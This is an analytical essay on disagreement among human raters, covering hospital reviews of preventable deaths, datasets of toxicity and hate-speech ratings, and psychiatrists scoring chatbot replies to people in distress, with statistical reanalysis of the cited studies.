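If missing feedback causes disagreement, reviewers of hospital records should agree more on what happened to a patient than on whether somebody could have prevented it. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) compared the two questions on the same records in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*. They took 50 records of patients who had died in a Maastricht hospital and asked the hospital's review committee to judge them again. The committee did so some years after its first verdicts, without access to those verdicts. Each time, one specialist studied the record and presented the case to the committee, which discussed it and decided. The same specialist presented both times in 31 cases, and the presenter changed in the other 19.

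The committee first decided whether an adverse event had occurred, meaning harm caused by what a caregiver or the healthcare system did or failed to do. If it found one, it decided whether the event was potentially preventable. The table compares the committee's two verdicts.

| Question | Presenter | Cases | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did an adverse event occur? | Same | 31 | 0.61 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
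| Did an adverse event occur? | Different | 19 | 0.66 | 0.30 to 1 |
| Was it preventable? | Same | 12 | 0.64 | 0.18 to 1 |
| Was it preventable? | Different | 11 | 0.03 | 0 to 0.55 |

Changing the presenter made no visible difference to the verdicts on harm, but agreement on preventability fell to chance level. The feedback view predicts this pattern. The evidence is thin, though, because only some of the records contained an event to judge. The kappa of 0.03 comes from 11 events, and the verdicts matched on five of them. Its interval overlaps with all the others in the table.

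One of the published figures is also wrong. Klein and colleagues report that raw agreement on preventability with the same presenter was 57% and kappa was 0.64, but kappa can never be higher than raw agreement. The table for all the records shows matching verdicts on 15 of 23 events. Subtracting the 5 matches out of 11 with different presenters leaves 10 out of 12, or 83%, which gives a kappa of 0.64. The 57% is therefore probably a misprint.

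Of the eight events on which the committee contradicted itself, seven changed from preventable to not preventable. With so few events this could be chance, but the committee may have become more reluctant to call harm preventable. One would not expect such a shift in its general standard if each presenter had imagined a different alternative for each patient.

The question about harm is not purely factual either. To find an adverse event, the committee had to decide that care had caused the outcome, which requires some thought about how the patient would have done with different care. The committee also agreed that the harm had possibly contributed to the patient's death in 21 of 22 events. That is a causal question too, but the word "possibly" makes it hard to answer no.

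### Larger reviews of hospital deaths

Two larger studies had individual doctors rate how preventable a death was. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed 653 reviews of 191 deaths in Britain and 383 reviews of 111 deaths in the United States. The reviewers were practising doctors who received at least a day of training, which aimed to ensure that any remaining differences were matters of opinion rather than the result of overlooked notes or a misunderstood form. Each reviewer rated preventability both on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not" and as a likelihood from 0 to 100.

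| Share of variance | Britain, five points | Britain, 0 to 100 | US, five points | US, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death itself | 27% | 27% | 23% | 22% |
| Reviewer's general leniency | 14% | 9% | 17% | 7% |
| Remainder | 58% | 64% | 60% | 71% |

The first row is the ICC of a single review. Only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the deaths under review. Most of the rest was pattern and occasion noise. The number of points on the scale hardly mattered.

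In each country, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of their ratings. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the effects of reviewers' leniency and inconsistency, fewer than 1% of deaths remained in those categories. So when one doctor judged a death preventable, most colleagues would probably not have agreed.

Averaging several reviews reduces the noise. If one review has reliability $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ independent reviews:

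$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.25$, it takes 12 reviews of each death to reach a reliability of 0.80, the level Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for decisions about individual cases.

In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital from 0 to 100. The physicians all read the same structured summary of each death instead of searching the records themselves, so differences in what they had found cannot explain their disagreement. The summary described any care that could have been better but did not say whether the care had been appropriate. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.14.

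Kobewka and colleagues report that the average of four ratings had a reliability of 0.68, which does not follow from the figure for one. The formula gives

$$\frac{4 \times 0.14}{1 + 3 \times 0.14} \approx 0.39$$

Conversely, a reliability of 0.68 for four reviewers would require about 0.35 for one. The two figures might come from different versions of the ICC, only one of which counts differences in leniency as error. But those differences would then have to make up about 60% of the variance, compared with 7% to 17% in the British and US reviews. A hospital that relied on the 0.68 would think four reviewers were nearly enough, but the single-reviewer figure implies it needs about 25 to reach 0.80.

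A second analysis in the same study also suggests low reliability. Kobewka and colleagues fitted a model that sorted the deaths into two groups and labelled 8.4% of them "possibly preventable". Even for a death in that group, each physician had a 50% chance of rating it 25 or less and only a 25% chance of rating it above 50. If the physicians' ratings are independent within the group, all four would rate such a death at 50 or below about a third of the time.

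### Unclear definitions and rare events

Missing feedback could explain these results, but so could the lack of a clear definition, which Klein and colleagues themselves blame. Their committee counted an event as preventable if, in retrospect, "certain measures" could have prevented it. One doctor might take this to include anything that would have helped, and another only what a competent colleague would have done at the time. That disagreement would be about the rule, so a better rule could resolve it.

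Other studies define preventability differently. *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients* (2024), a national Dutch study, classifies an event as potentially preventable if the care fell below the level one can expect of the doctor or hospital. Reviewers using this definition compare the care with a professional standard instead of judging what would have happened otherwise. Klein and colleagues called for an international definition in 2018. Preventability scales still differ, so *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a reporting guideline that Klein helped write, recommends that researchers state which scale they used.

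Reviewers in Ottawa disagreed even when they were given a definition. Kobewka and colleagues told them to estimate the probability that the patient would have survived until discharge with care that peers would agree was standard. This definition specified which measures counted and how long the patient had to survive, but reliability was still 0.14.

The Ottawa figure may also be low because preventable deaths are rare. The physicians gave a rating of exactly 0 in 80% of cases, and the ICC is low when the items hardly differ. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (2026) shows the same effect on kappa. General practitioners who judged whether prisoners had suffered avoidable harm agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12.

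Rarity cannot explain the Maastricht result, because the committee considered 17 of the 23 events preventable the first time and 11 the second. A loose definition could explain that result, and rarity could explain the Ottawa one, but neither explains both. The hospital evidence therefore doesn't establish that reviewers disagree because of the missing alternative.

Two other results fit the feedback view somewhat better. In the prison study, the general practitioners and the research team agreed on only 69% of 335 cases. The practitioners often saw harm where the team saw poor care that had done no harm, so the two groups could agree that the care was poor but disagree about its effects. In *Trauma-related preventable death* (2024), five specialists reviewed the deaths of 36 severely injured patients in Amsterdam. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.47 on whether a patient could have survived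 and 0.30 on whether the death was preventable. But whether a patient could have survived is also a counterfactual question, so the lower agreement on preventability may reflect different ideas of good care.

Reviewers agree much more when the question is about what happened. In *E-MPATHY* (2026), district and provincial committees in Indonesia classified the underlying causes of 113 maternal deaths with a kappa of 0.86. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* (2024), reviewers of 430 surgical deaths reached 0.89 on whether there had been a non-technical error, such as poor communication. Both groups used a structured tool, so clear categories may explain part of the agreement; the surgical reviewers' kappa was 0.83 before the researchers refined their tool. Review procedure can have a larger effect. In *A framework to assess patient-reported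 adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three pairs of reviewers began with kappas of 0.14 to 0.33 and reached 0.62 to 0.76 after they rated the cases again. However, as the study of paired physicians showed, agreement within a pair need not extend to reviewers outside it.

These high kappas are also a problem for the feedback view. The Indonesian committees could not learn whether they had identified the true cause of a death, and the Maastricht committee never found out whether it had been right about harm, but they still agreed. So a lack of feedback does not by itself predict disagreement. Doctors who have learned from the same textbooks what a haemorrhage looks like can recognise one in a record without confirmation. They seem to disagree when they also have to imagine something that the record cannot contain. Preventability resembles the questions with missing context in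 this respect, except that nobody can supply the missing fact.

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues recommend that hospitals ask how good the care was instead of whether a death was preventable. They argue that counterfactual reasoning is "notoriously difficult" and that doctors judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly. It is doubtful that this change would raise agreement, because before their discussions the paired physicians agreed less with outsiders on the quality of care than on whether care had caused the harm.

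### Advice, plans and forecasts from AI

Studies such as HealthBench and MultiPref asked people whether a response met a criterion or which of two responses was better. They did not ask what would have happened to the user, so applying the hospital results to AI oversight is an inference.

Advice is the most obvious case. Suppose a user turns down a job on a chatbot's advice. The user will never learn how the job would have gone, and the overseer who rated the advice will probably learn nothing about the user. Overseers can still agree on whether the chatbot stated the salary correctly, but they are likely to agree less on whether the advice left the user better off.

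The same applies to plans. If an AI agent proposes two ways to move a company's records to a new system, the company will carry out only one. If that plan goes badly, overseers can argue indefinitely about whether the other would have gone better. When an overseer blocks an agent's action as too dangerous, nobody sees whether it would have done any damage, just as nobody sees how a rejected job candidate would have performed. Some AI safety research has a related problem, because waiting to learn from a failure may be too dangerous.

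Forecasts vary more in how much feedback they give overseers. A forecast of next week's sales gives them feedback almost as good as a weather forecaster's, while a forecast for 2040 can't be checked until too late to teach them anything. A conditional forecast, such as what sales would be if the company raised its prices, can be checked only if the company does raise them. Computer code often gives good feedback, because an overseer can run it and see within minutes whether it passes its tests. But the tests don't show whether a different design would have been easier to maintain.

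Developers can get some of the missing feedback by giving one kind of advice to a random half of a large group of users and another kind to the rest, then comparing the results. Overseers could learn from this which kind works better on average, much as doctors learn from clinical trials, but it would not settle a dispute about which kind is better for a particular user.

A developer could also test the feedback view directly by asking the same overseers two questions about each plan: what it contains, and whether an alternative would have worked better. Both questions would need equally precise definitions and about the same share of "yes" answers. Otherwise the comparison would have the same weaknesses as the hospital studies.

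## Whether the text or the rater drives disagreement about harmful content

Suppose one moderator removes a post and another leaves it up. The post may be borderline, in which case the platform could collect more votes on it. One moderator may be stricter in general, in which case the platform could correct for that strictness. Or the two may differ only on posts of this kind, perhaps because one reads a word as a slur and the other as banter between friends. The platform could then think harder about who should judge such posts.

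Research on harmful language can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the rater better than research in most other fields, because several public datasets record each rater's vote along with facts about that rater.

### Datasets that keep every vote

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected the largest dataset by asking people in the United States how toxic they found social media comments (*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*). *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) introduced the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, whose raters answered ten questions about each comment, on topics ranging from disrespect to genocide. Pei and Jurgens (2023) built POPQUORN with raters who matched the US population in sex, age and race (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*). Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited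 raters in 21 countries and gave them a questionnaire about their moral values (*D3CODE*). For DICES, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had raters judge whether a chatbot's last reply was safe after testers had tried to provoke it (*DICES Dataset*).

| Dataset | Quality rated | Items | Raters | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Hatefulness | 50,070 | 11,143 | about 4 |
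| POPQUORN | Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness | 4,554 | 4,309 | at least 24 |
| DICES (smaller part) | Safety | 350 | 104 | 104 |

Disagreement is common in these datasets, partly by design. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments in Kumar and colleagues' dataset, but one dissenter among five raters counts as disagreement. Half of the comments also came from the range of scores on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, where a pilot had found the least agreement. POPQUORN and D3CODE also favour comments near the middle of the scale. The disagreement rates in these datasets therefore don't show how often raters would disagree in ordinary moderation.

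In DICES, a small rate of rater error can look like deep disagreement over safety. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation in the smaller part of the dataset, and a single "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of questions at random, that rater would call $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28%, of safe conversations unsafe. Two such raters would disagree on 40% of safe conversations.

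### Separating a rater's strictness from the post

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus comes with a statistical model that estimates how strict each rater is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set out the general version. For a yes-or-no question it reduces to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \delta - \alpha$$

where $p$ is the chance that the rater says yes, $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how extreme the question is, and $\alpha$ is how much it takes for this rater to call something hateful. Differences in $\alpha$ are level noise.

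Suppose two raters have $\alpha$ values of −1 and 1, and a question has a $\delta$ of 0. If a comment's $\theta$ is 1, the raters say yes with probabilities of 88% and 50%, so they disagree half the time. If $\theta$ is 4, the probabilities are 99% and 95%, and they disagree about 5% of the time. The same difference in strictness therefore causes much more disagreement on a borderline comment than on an extreme one.

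This model assumes that a rater who is strict about insults to one group is equally strict about insults to every other group. Testing that assumption requires a model that lets each rater's strictness vary with the kind of text.

### A regression study of four datasets

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, fitted such models to every dataset in the table except DICES, using more than 205,000 ratings by over 8,000 people. Their predictors included up to 19 rater characteristics, such as age, education and attitudes to online abuse. They also measured over 300 text features, such as the number of slurs, named people or expressions of doubt, and dropped features that closely duplicated one another.

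With one text feature $w$ and one rater characteristic $a$, the model for rater $j$'s rating of post $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \beta w_i + \gamma a_j + \lambda w_i a_j + e_{ij}$$

The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ give each post and each rater their own starting level. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of wording on all raters, $\gamma$ is the effect of the rater's characteristic on every post, and $\lambda$ is the interaction between the two, such as hateful words affecting older raters more. The actual models had between 455 and 1,652 effects each. Maurer and colleagues used a method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, and counted an effect as surviving if its 90% interval excluded zero.

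Earlier studies often left out the rater term $v_j$. Pei and Jurgens, for example, allowed for differences between posts but not between individual raters, and found significant effects of race, age and non-binary gender in POPQUORN. Maurer and colleagues repeated that analysis with and without $v_j$. The table shows effects in points on the five-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Rater characteristic | Post term only | Post and rater terms |
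|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with Asian) | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic (compared with Asian) | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| Non-binary (compared with men) | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) |

The estimates barely changed, but the standard errors more than tripled and no demographic effect remained significant. Each person had rated about 50 comments, and the first model treated those ratings as if they came from different people. One unusually strict Hispanic rater would have counted as about 50 pieces of evidence about Hispanic raters.

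The change in the standard errors also indicates how much individual strictness matters. If each rater gives $m$ ratings and a share $\rho$ of the variation between ratings of the same comment comes from raters' general strictness, ignoring this makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. The factor here is 3.56, so $\rho$ is about 0.24. About a quarter of the variation between ratings of the same comment would then be level noise that demographics do not explain, and most of the rest would be pattern and occasion noise.

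POPQUORN has 262 raters, too few to tell whether race or age has an effect. A researcher would need about 12.7 times as many, or roughly 3,300, to bring the standard errors back to their original size.

### What survived

No rater characteristic remained as a predictor on its own in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech. In POPQUORN, five of the seven remaining effects were features of wording. Comments with more hateful or negative words received higher ratings. Words about moral failings were associated with lower ratings, apparently because people often used them ironically or in arguments about ethics. One of the two remaining interactions was between age and hateful words, which raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

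In Measuring Hate Speech, 11 of the 15 surviving effects came from wording, but only the effect of negative words appeared in both datasets. Older conservatives gave lower scores than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger ones. There also seemed to be an interaction between Hindu raters and misspelled or non-standard words, but Maurer and colleagues traced it to chance. Comments full of such words happened to go to more Hindu raters, who mostly considered them not hateful.

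The other two datasets gave different results. Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE raters into two similar halves and fitted a model to each. No feature of wording survived on its own in either half, but one moral value, how much a rater cares about protecting vulnerable people, did in both. About 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between harmful words and rater characteristics. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, even though the raters had judged the same comments under the same instructions.

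Only two rater characteristics remained predictors on their own in all three samples from Kumar and colleagues' data: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater wanted it removed. Both nearly restate the toxicity question. Including them may also have hidden effects of identity. Kumar and colleagues had found that the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters, although their model had neither a post term nor a rater term. If that effect is real, LGBTQ+ raters are probably also less comfortable seeing such comments, and the newer model would attribute the difference to their discomfort.

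### Predicting harshness and predicting disagreement

It is tempting to conclude from the first two datasets that the text drives disagreement and the rater does not. But Maurer and colleagues predicted how high a rating would be, and, as with the HealthBench criteria, what predicts a verdict need not predict disagreement. Subtracting rater $k$'s rating of a post from rater $j$'s gives

$$x_{ij} - x_{ik} = (v_j - v_k) + (\gamma + \lambda w_i)(a_j - a_k) + (e_{ij} - e_{ik})$$

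The effect of wording shared by all raters, $\beta w_i$, has dropped out. Most of the surviving effects in POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech are of this kind, so within this model they don't predict disagreement. The interactions do, because hateful words that affect older raters more than younger ones will make the two groups' ratings differ.

Wording could also cause disagreement by making the leftover term $e$ more variable, for instance if a joke is hard to interpret. This model cannot detect that effect because its leftover term has the same variance for every post. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) predicts the spread of ratings directly.

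### Attitudes towards particular kinds of post

Some of the best evidence for interactions comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). They had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English and five contained swearing. The table shows how raters' views correlated with their average ratings of how racist the first two kinds of post were and how offensive the swearing was.

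| Rater's view | Anti-Black posts | African American English | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | no clear link |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | no clear link | 0.25 |

Raters with racist beliefs saw less racism in the anti-Black posts and slightly more in the harmless dialect posts. They are lenient about one kind of post and strict about another, so a single number for strictness cannot represent them. A rater's race mattered less than these beliefs. Black raters found the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than White raters did (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not clearly differ on the dialect posts.

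The correlation of −0.57 partly reflects overlap between the two measures. The scale for racist beliefs covers denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts is by someone who claims to get no benefits from being white. People who believe that claim will naturally not call it racist. Five posts of each kind are also too few to represent all such posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and those with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings.

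This conflicts less with the null results from POPQUORN than it seems to. Sap and colleagues compared raters' averages in the first study and included a rater term in the second, so they did not treat one person's ratings as if they came from many people. They also measured attitudes relevant to the posts and analysed each kind of post separately. Analysing all posts together would partly cancel out opposite reactions to anti-Black posts and to dialect. Maurer and colleagues could have detected these opposite reactions only as interactions, and their method removes all but the clearest of several hundred effects.

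### How much people in the same group agree

DICES allows a similar test for race and gender. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed it using a model with terms for both raters and conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations did. For example, East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than White men of rating a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. These estimates rest on few people, since the data include only 24 East Asian raters of any gender. Age had a strong effect, but the paper's text and one of its captions contradict each other on the direction of that effect.

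Homan and colleagues illustrate the role of race with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters.

That gap is large, but most of the disagreement would remain if all the raters came from one group. A randomly chosen Black rater and White rater disagree 55% of the time about whether the conversation is unsafe, compared with 48% for two White raters and 44% for two Black raters. Homan and colleagues presumably chose this example because race mattered in it, so the difference should usually be smaller.

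D3CODE shows the same for regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans agreed with one another at 0.14 and with people elsewhere at 0.11. In sub-Saharan Africa the figures were 0.14 and 0.10, and in the region around China both were 0.09. Where raters live is therefore a poor predictor of whether two of them will agree. Grouping people by moral values was not consistently more predictive, with agreement inside the six groups ranging from 0.07 to 0.18.

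Effects of raters' identity may be easier to find in judgments of harmful content than in other tasks. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic characteristics do not consistently explain differences between raters on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

### Kinds of post that people dispute

Posts about social groups are among the most disputed. In D3CODE, the average spread of votes was 0.47 for comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, 0.41 for comments that Davani and colleagues picked because earlier raters had disagreed about them, and 0.31 for comments with moral language. One comment complained about transgender athletes and feminism. The majority called it offensive in four of the eight regions, including North America, and inoffensive in the other four, including Western Europe. The paper describes the measure both as the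 spread of individual votes and as the spread of regional majorities, so it is unclear how much of the 0.47 is disagreement between regions.

People outside a targeted group sometimes judge content about it more strictly than its members do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Total disagreement between the two was highest for content about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Outsiders may be overcautious about these groups, or insiders may recognise uses of language that outsiders misread.

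Reclaimed slurs are a likely example. When posts in African American English contained one, Sap and colleagues' more conservative raters considered the posts significantly more racist than less conservative raters did. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that agreement about slurs is low even within the communities they target. Quoting a slur to condemn it causes a related problem, and *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* notes that classifiers wrongly flag such counterspeech as hateful.

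Irony and missing context make it hard to know what the writer meant. A reply that looks like abuse may be a joke that the rest of the thread would explain. But even when annotators judged comments in context in *ToxiREX* (2026), agreement scores for toxicity were only between 0.32 and 0.60. *ToxiREX* also sorted some of the disagreements by cause and found that one disagreement could produce others. For example, if two annotators disagree about whether a comment implies anything toxic, they will also disagree about what it implies. Counting these as separate disagreements makes the comment look more divisive than it is.

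### What happens to disputed posts in moderation

Platforms rely heavily on classifiers, so the way researchers label training data affects which posts stay up. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, dataset creators settled disagreements by simple majority for 48 datasets, brought in additional annotators for 27 and held meetings for eight. For another nine, they discarded the disputed posts. If a classifier is trained and tested without those posts, its test score will overstate its performance. More than half of the datasets do not report who the annotators were.

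The resulting classifiers match some people's views better than others'. Kumar and colleagues found that only half of their participants agreed with Perspective about comments it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. Instagram's tool for discouraging abusive comments flagged only 27% of the comments that most participants considered toxic. Adjusting Perspective's threshold to each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while adjusting it to each individual improved it by 86%. Some of the extra gain may be overfitting, since each participant rated only 20 comments, but it fits the evidence that people differ a lot within groups.

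Personal thresholds can work for filters that hide comments from one reader, but not for deciding whether a post stays up for everyone. For that decision, Maurer and colleagues suggest sending posts on certain topics to human reviewers, because a classifier that has learned to react to words such as "Muslim" or "Jew" may flag harmless posts. They also recommend having many women from different backgrounds rate posts with slurs against women.

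Language models can also rate posts, but their thresholds differ from people's. Sachdeva and Boudol used nine models to rate comments on the Measuring Hate Speech questions. The models ranked comments much as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but only labelled comments as dehumanising, violent or genocidal when the content was more extreme than people required. A platform that replaced its human raters with these models could make more consistent decisions but still miss posts that people consider dangerous.

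## Whether expertise reduces disagreement

Most of the raters in these moderation datasets were members of the public. A developer whose raters disagree might hope that psychiatrists, pathologists or lawyers, who cost more but know the subject, would agree more often.

Training could either increase or reduce agreement. Members of a profession learn the same definitions and practise on similar examples, so their judgements should converge. But training and practice also give people firm opinions. A psychiatrist with twenty years' experience has a settled way of talking to suicidal patients, and a colleague may have settled on a different one. Experts might therefore have better reasons for their judgements than laypeople but still disagree as much.

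Repeat judgements can help distinguish these possibilities. An expert with a settled method should give the same verdict on the same item months later, even if colleagues disagree. A group of such experts would have little occasion noise but a lot of level noise and stable pattern noise.

### Experts and the public on the same replies

In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional-support replies, two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public scored replies from the same pool, so the two groups can be compared directly. The public used a simplified version of the same rubric. The last column of the table uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how many members of the public are needed for their average score to be as reliable as one trained rater's score.

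| Behaviour | Trained raters (kappa) | Public (ICC) | Members of the public per trained rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 10 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.08 | 8 |

The trained raters agreed with each other far more than members of the public did on all three behaviours. The kappas have the same form as those for HelpSteer2, which is roughly comparable to an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

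Expertise may not be the only reason the trained raters agreed more. Both came from one university's counselling programme, so they had probably learned the same concepts from the same teachers. Each also scored 60 replies, while each member of the public scored three and had little chance to get used to the rubric.

Both groups agreed least about endorsement, so training did not remove whatever makes that question hard. On endorsement, agreement between the average public score and the trained raters' average (0.41) was about the same as agreement between the two trained raters (0.40). This comparison slightly favors the public, because averaging the two trained raters' scores cancels some of their individual noise.

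### Psychiatrists with different standards

More senior clinicians agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Four chatbots wrote 360 replies to invented messages in the voice of people with mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists discussed the rating scales and practised for 90 minutes, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

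| Factor | ICC of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Boundaries (clarity about the AI's limits) | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 |
| Correctness | 0.20 |
| Empathy | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 0.26 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 |
| Active listening | 0.30 |

These figures are very low, even for correctness, where one might expect medical training to help most. This may be partly because the replies were similar in quality, which lowers any ICC. But the most lenient psychiatrist (A) and the strictest (C) gave the same score in only 33% of comparisons.

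Disagreement varied by subject. Jafari and colleagues measured how far, on average, the three psychiatrists' scores lay from their mean. This deviation is 0.44 points for scores of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. It averaged 0.46 for replies about ADHD, the lowest of any subject, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.60 for suicidal thoughts.

Jafari and colleagues stress that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, though in their figures disagreement was marginally higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. They suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and differ over how directive a chatbot should be. Guidelines for suicide are more prescriptive than those for ADHD, so if loose guidelines were the main cause, the psychiatrists should have disagreed more about ADHD. However, the difference between suicide and ADHD is only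 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), and comparing subjects from near the top and the bottom of a list of ten will usually show some gap.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different philosophies. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was content with most replies that could not. Expert B worried about replies so cold that the user would close the chat and never try again. Expert C wanted replies to consider the user's culture and state explicitly what an AI cannot do.

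On the boundaries factor, the experts' different standards led to different scores. Expert C gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. A's scores averaged 3.82, compared with 2.13 for C.

Most of this is level noise. The gap between the averages is 1.69 points, while the published counts imply that each psychiatrist's own scores had a variance of only about 0.35 on average. The constant gap therefore accounts for about

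$$\frac{1.69^2/2}{1.69^2/2 + 0.35} \approx 80\%$$

of the variation in these two psychiatrists' scores. Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.20 for boundaries and conclude that when one rater scored high, others scored low. But a constant gap can also make alpha negative. The ICC allows for the gap separately and is slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists seem to have ranked the replies in weakly similar orders.

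Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. That seems too pessimistic about this factor. A sentence in the rubric saying whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI would probably remove most of the gap. Experts can apply a rule they would not have chosen, as content moderators do, but the developer would have to decide which rule to write.

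Expert C's wider philosophy is harder to establish. C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78), which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C found the replies more dangerous than the other experts did. But they also write that 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean that C found the replies safer than the others did.

Differing philosophies probably don't explain all of the disagreement, either. Expert B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply and may imagine different people, so missing information may also contribute. The psychiatrists explained their standards only after rating, so the explanations may be tidier than the judgements were. Because nobody rated a reply twice, it is unclear how consistently each psychiatrist applied a standard.

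Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations, so each philosophy has only one representative. Expert C's strictness may be typical of culturally informed psychiatry or particular to Expert C. The study shows that three qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much after calibration, which is how Jafari and colleagues present it, but a sample of three is too small to show that psychiatrists usually do.

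### Narrower questions on the same subject

Three other psychiatrists agreed almost perfectly on a task that also concerned suicide. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist sorted them into four levels: a general mention of suicide, passive thoughts of death, active thoughts with signs of planning, and a recent or imminent attempt. Two colleagues then sorted 20 of the posts using the written definitions, without a training session, and the first psychiatrist sorted the same 20 again.

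Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.96 for each pair of psychiatrists. Each pair chose the same level for 17 or 18 of the 20 posts and never differed by more than one level.

The choice of psychiatrists and posts makes this result look stronger than it is. All three psychiatrists work in the same hospital department and may share conventions that are not in the written definitions. Krishnan and colleagues also deliberately collected more posts from the ends of the scale, where the level is easiest to recognise. Only about a tenth of the 516 posts describe passive thoughts of death, so the 20 probably include only about two. They therefore barely test the boundary between passive and active thoughts, which is hard for AI models.

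Even so, the sample probably does not explain the whole difference between matching on 85% to 90% of posts and matching on 33% of scores. Placing posts was also easier to agree on, because psychiatrists look for things the author wrote, such as a method, access to pills or a goodbye. Scoring a reply for empathy or likely harm requires them to predict how an unknown person would react to it.

Clinicians can agree fairly well when they judge an answer to a patient's message, although these two studies might suggest that experts agree only when they describe the message itself. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined human ratings for VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots that talk to suicidal users. Six licensed clinicians read 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians assigned to each. They filled in a form of 30 specific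 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions, from best practice to high potential for harm.

Alpha was 0.77. The clinicians were not unanimous on 25% of the ratings, which corresponds to a disagreement rate of 17% of rater pairs.

The form fixes the answers to some of the questions that divided the three psychiatrists. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that never reminds a user at risk that it is an AI cannot get the top rating for boundaries. Experts A and C would both have had to mark such a chatbot down, whatever they thought of the rule. So the clinicians' agreement shows only that they could set their own philosophies aside, not that they share one.

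The remaining disagreements were often large. In 27.5% of the disagreeing pairs, one clinician chose best practice and the other high potential for harm. The scoring rule makes such splits more likely because a single serious fault decides the rating for the whole dimension. If one clinician notices that the chatbot never gave a crisis number and the other misses it, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

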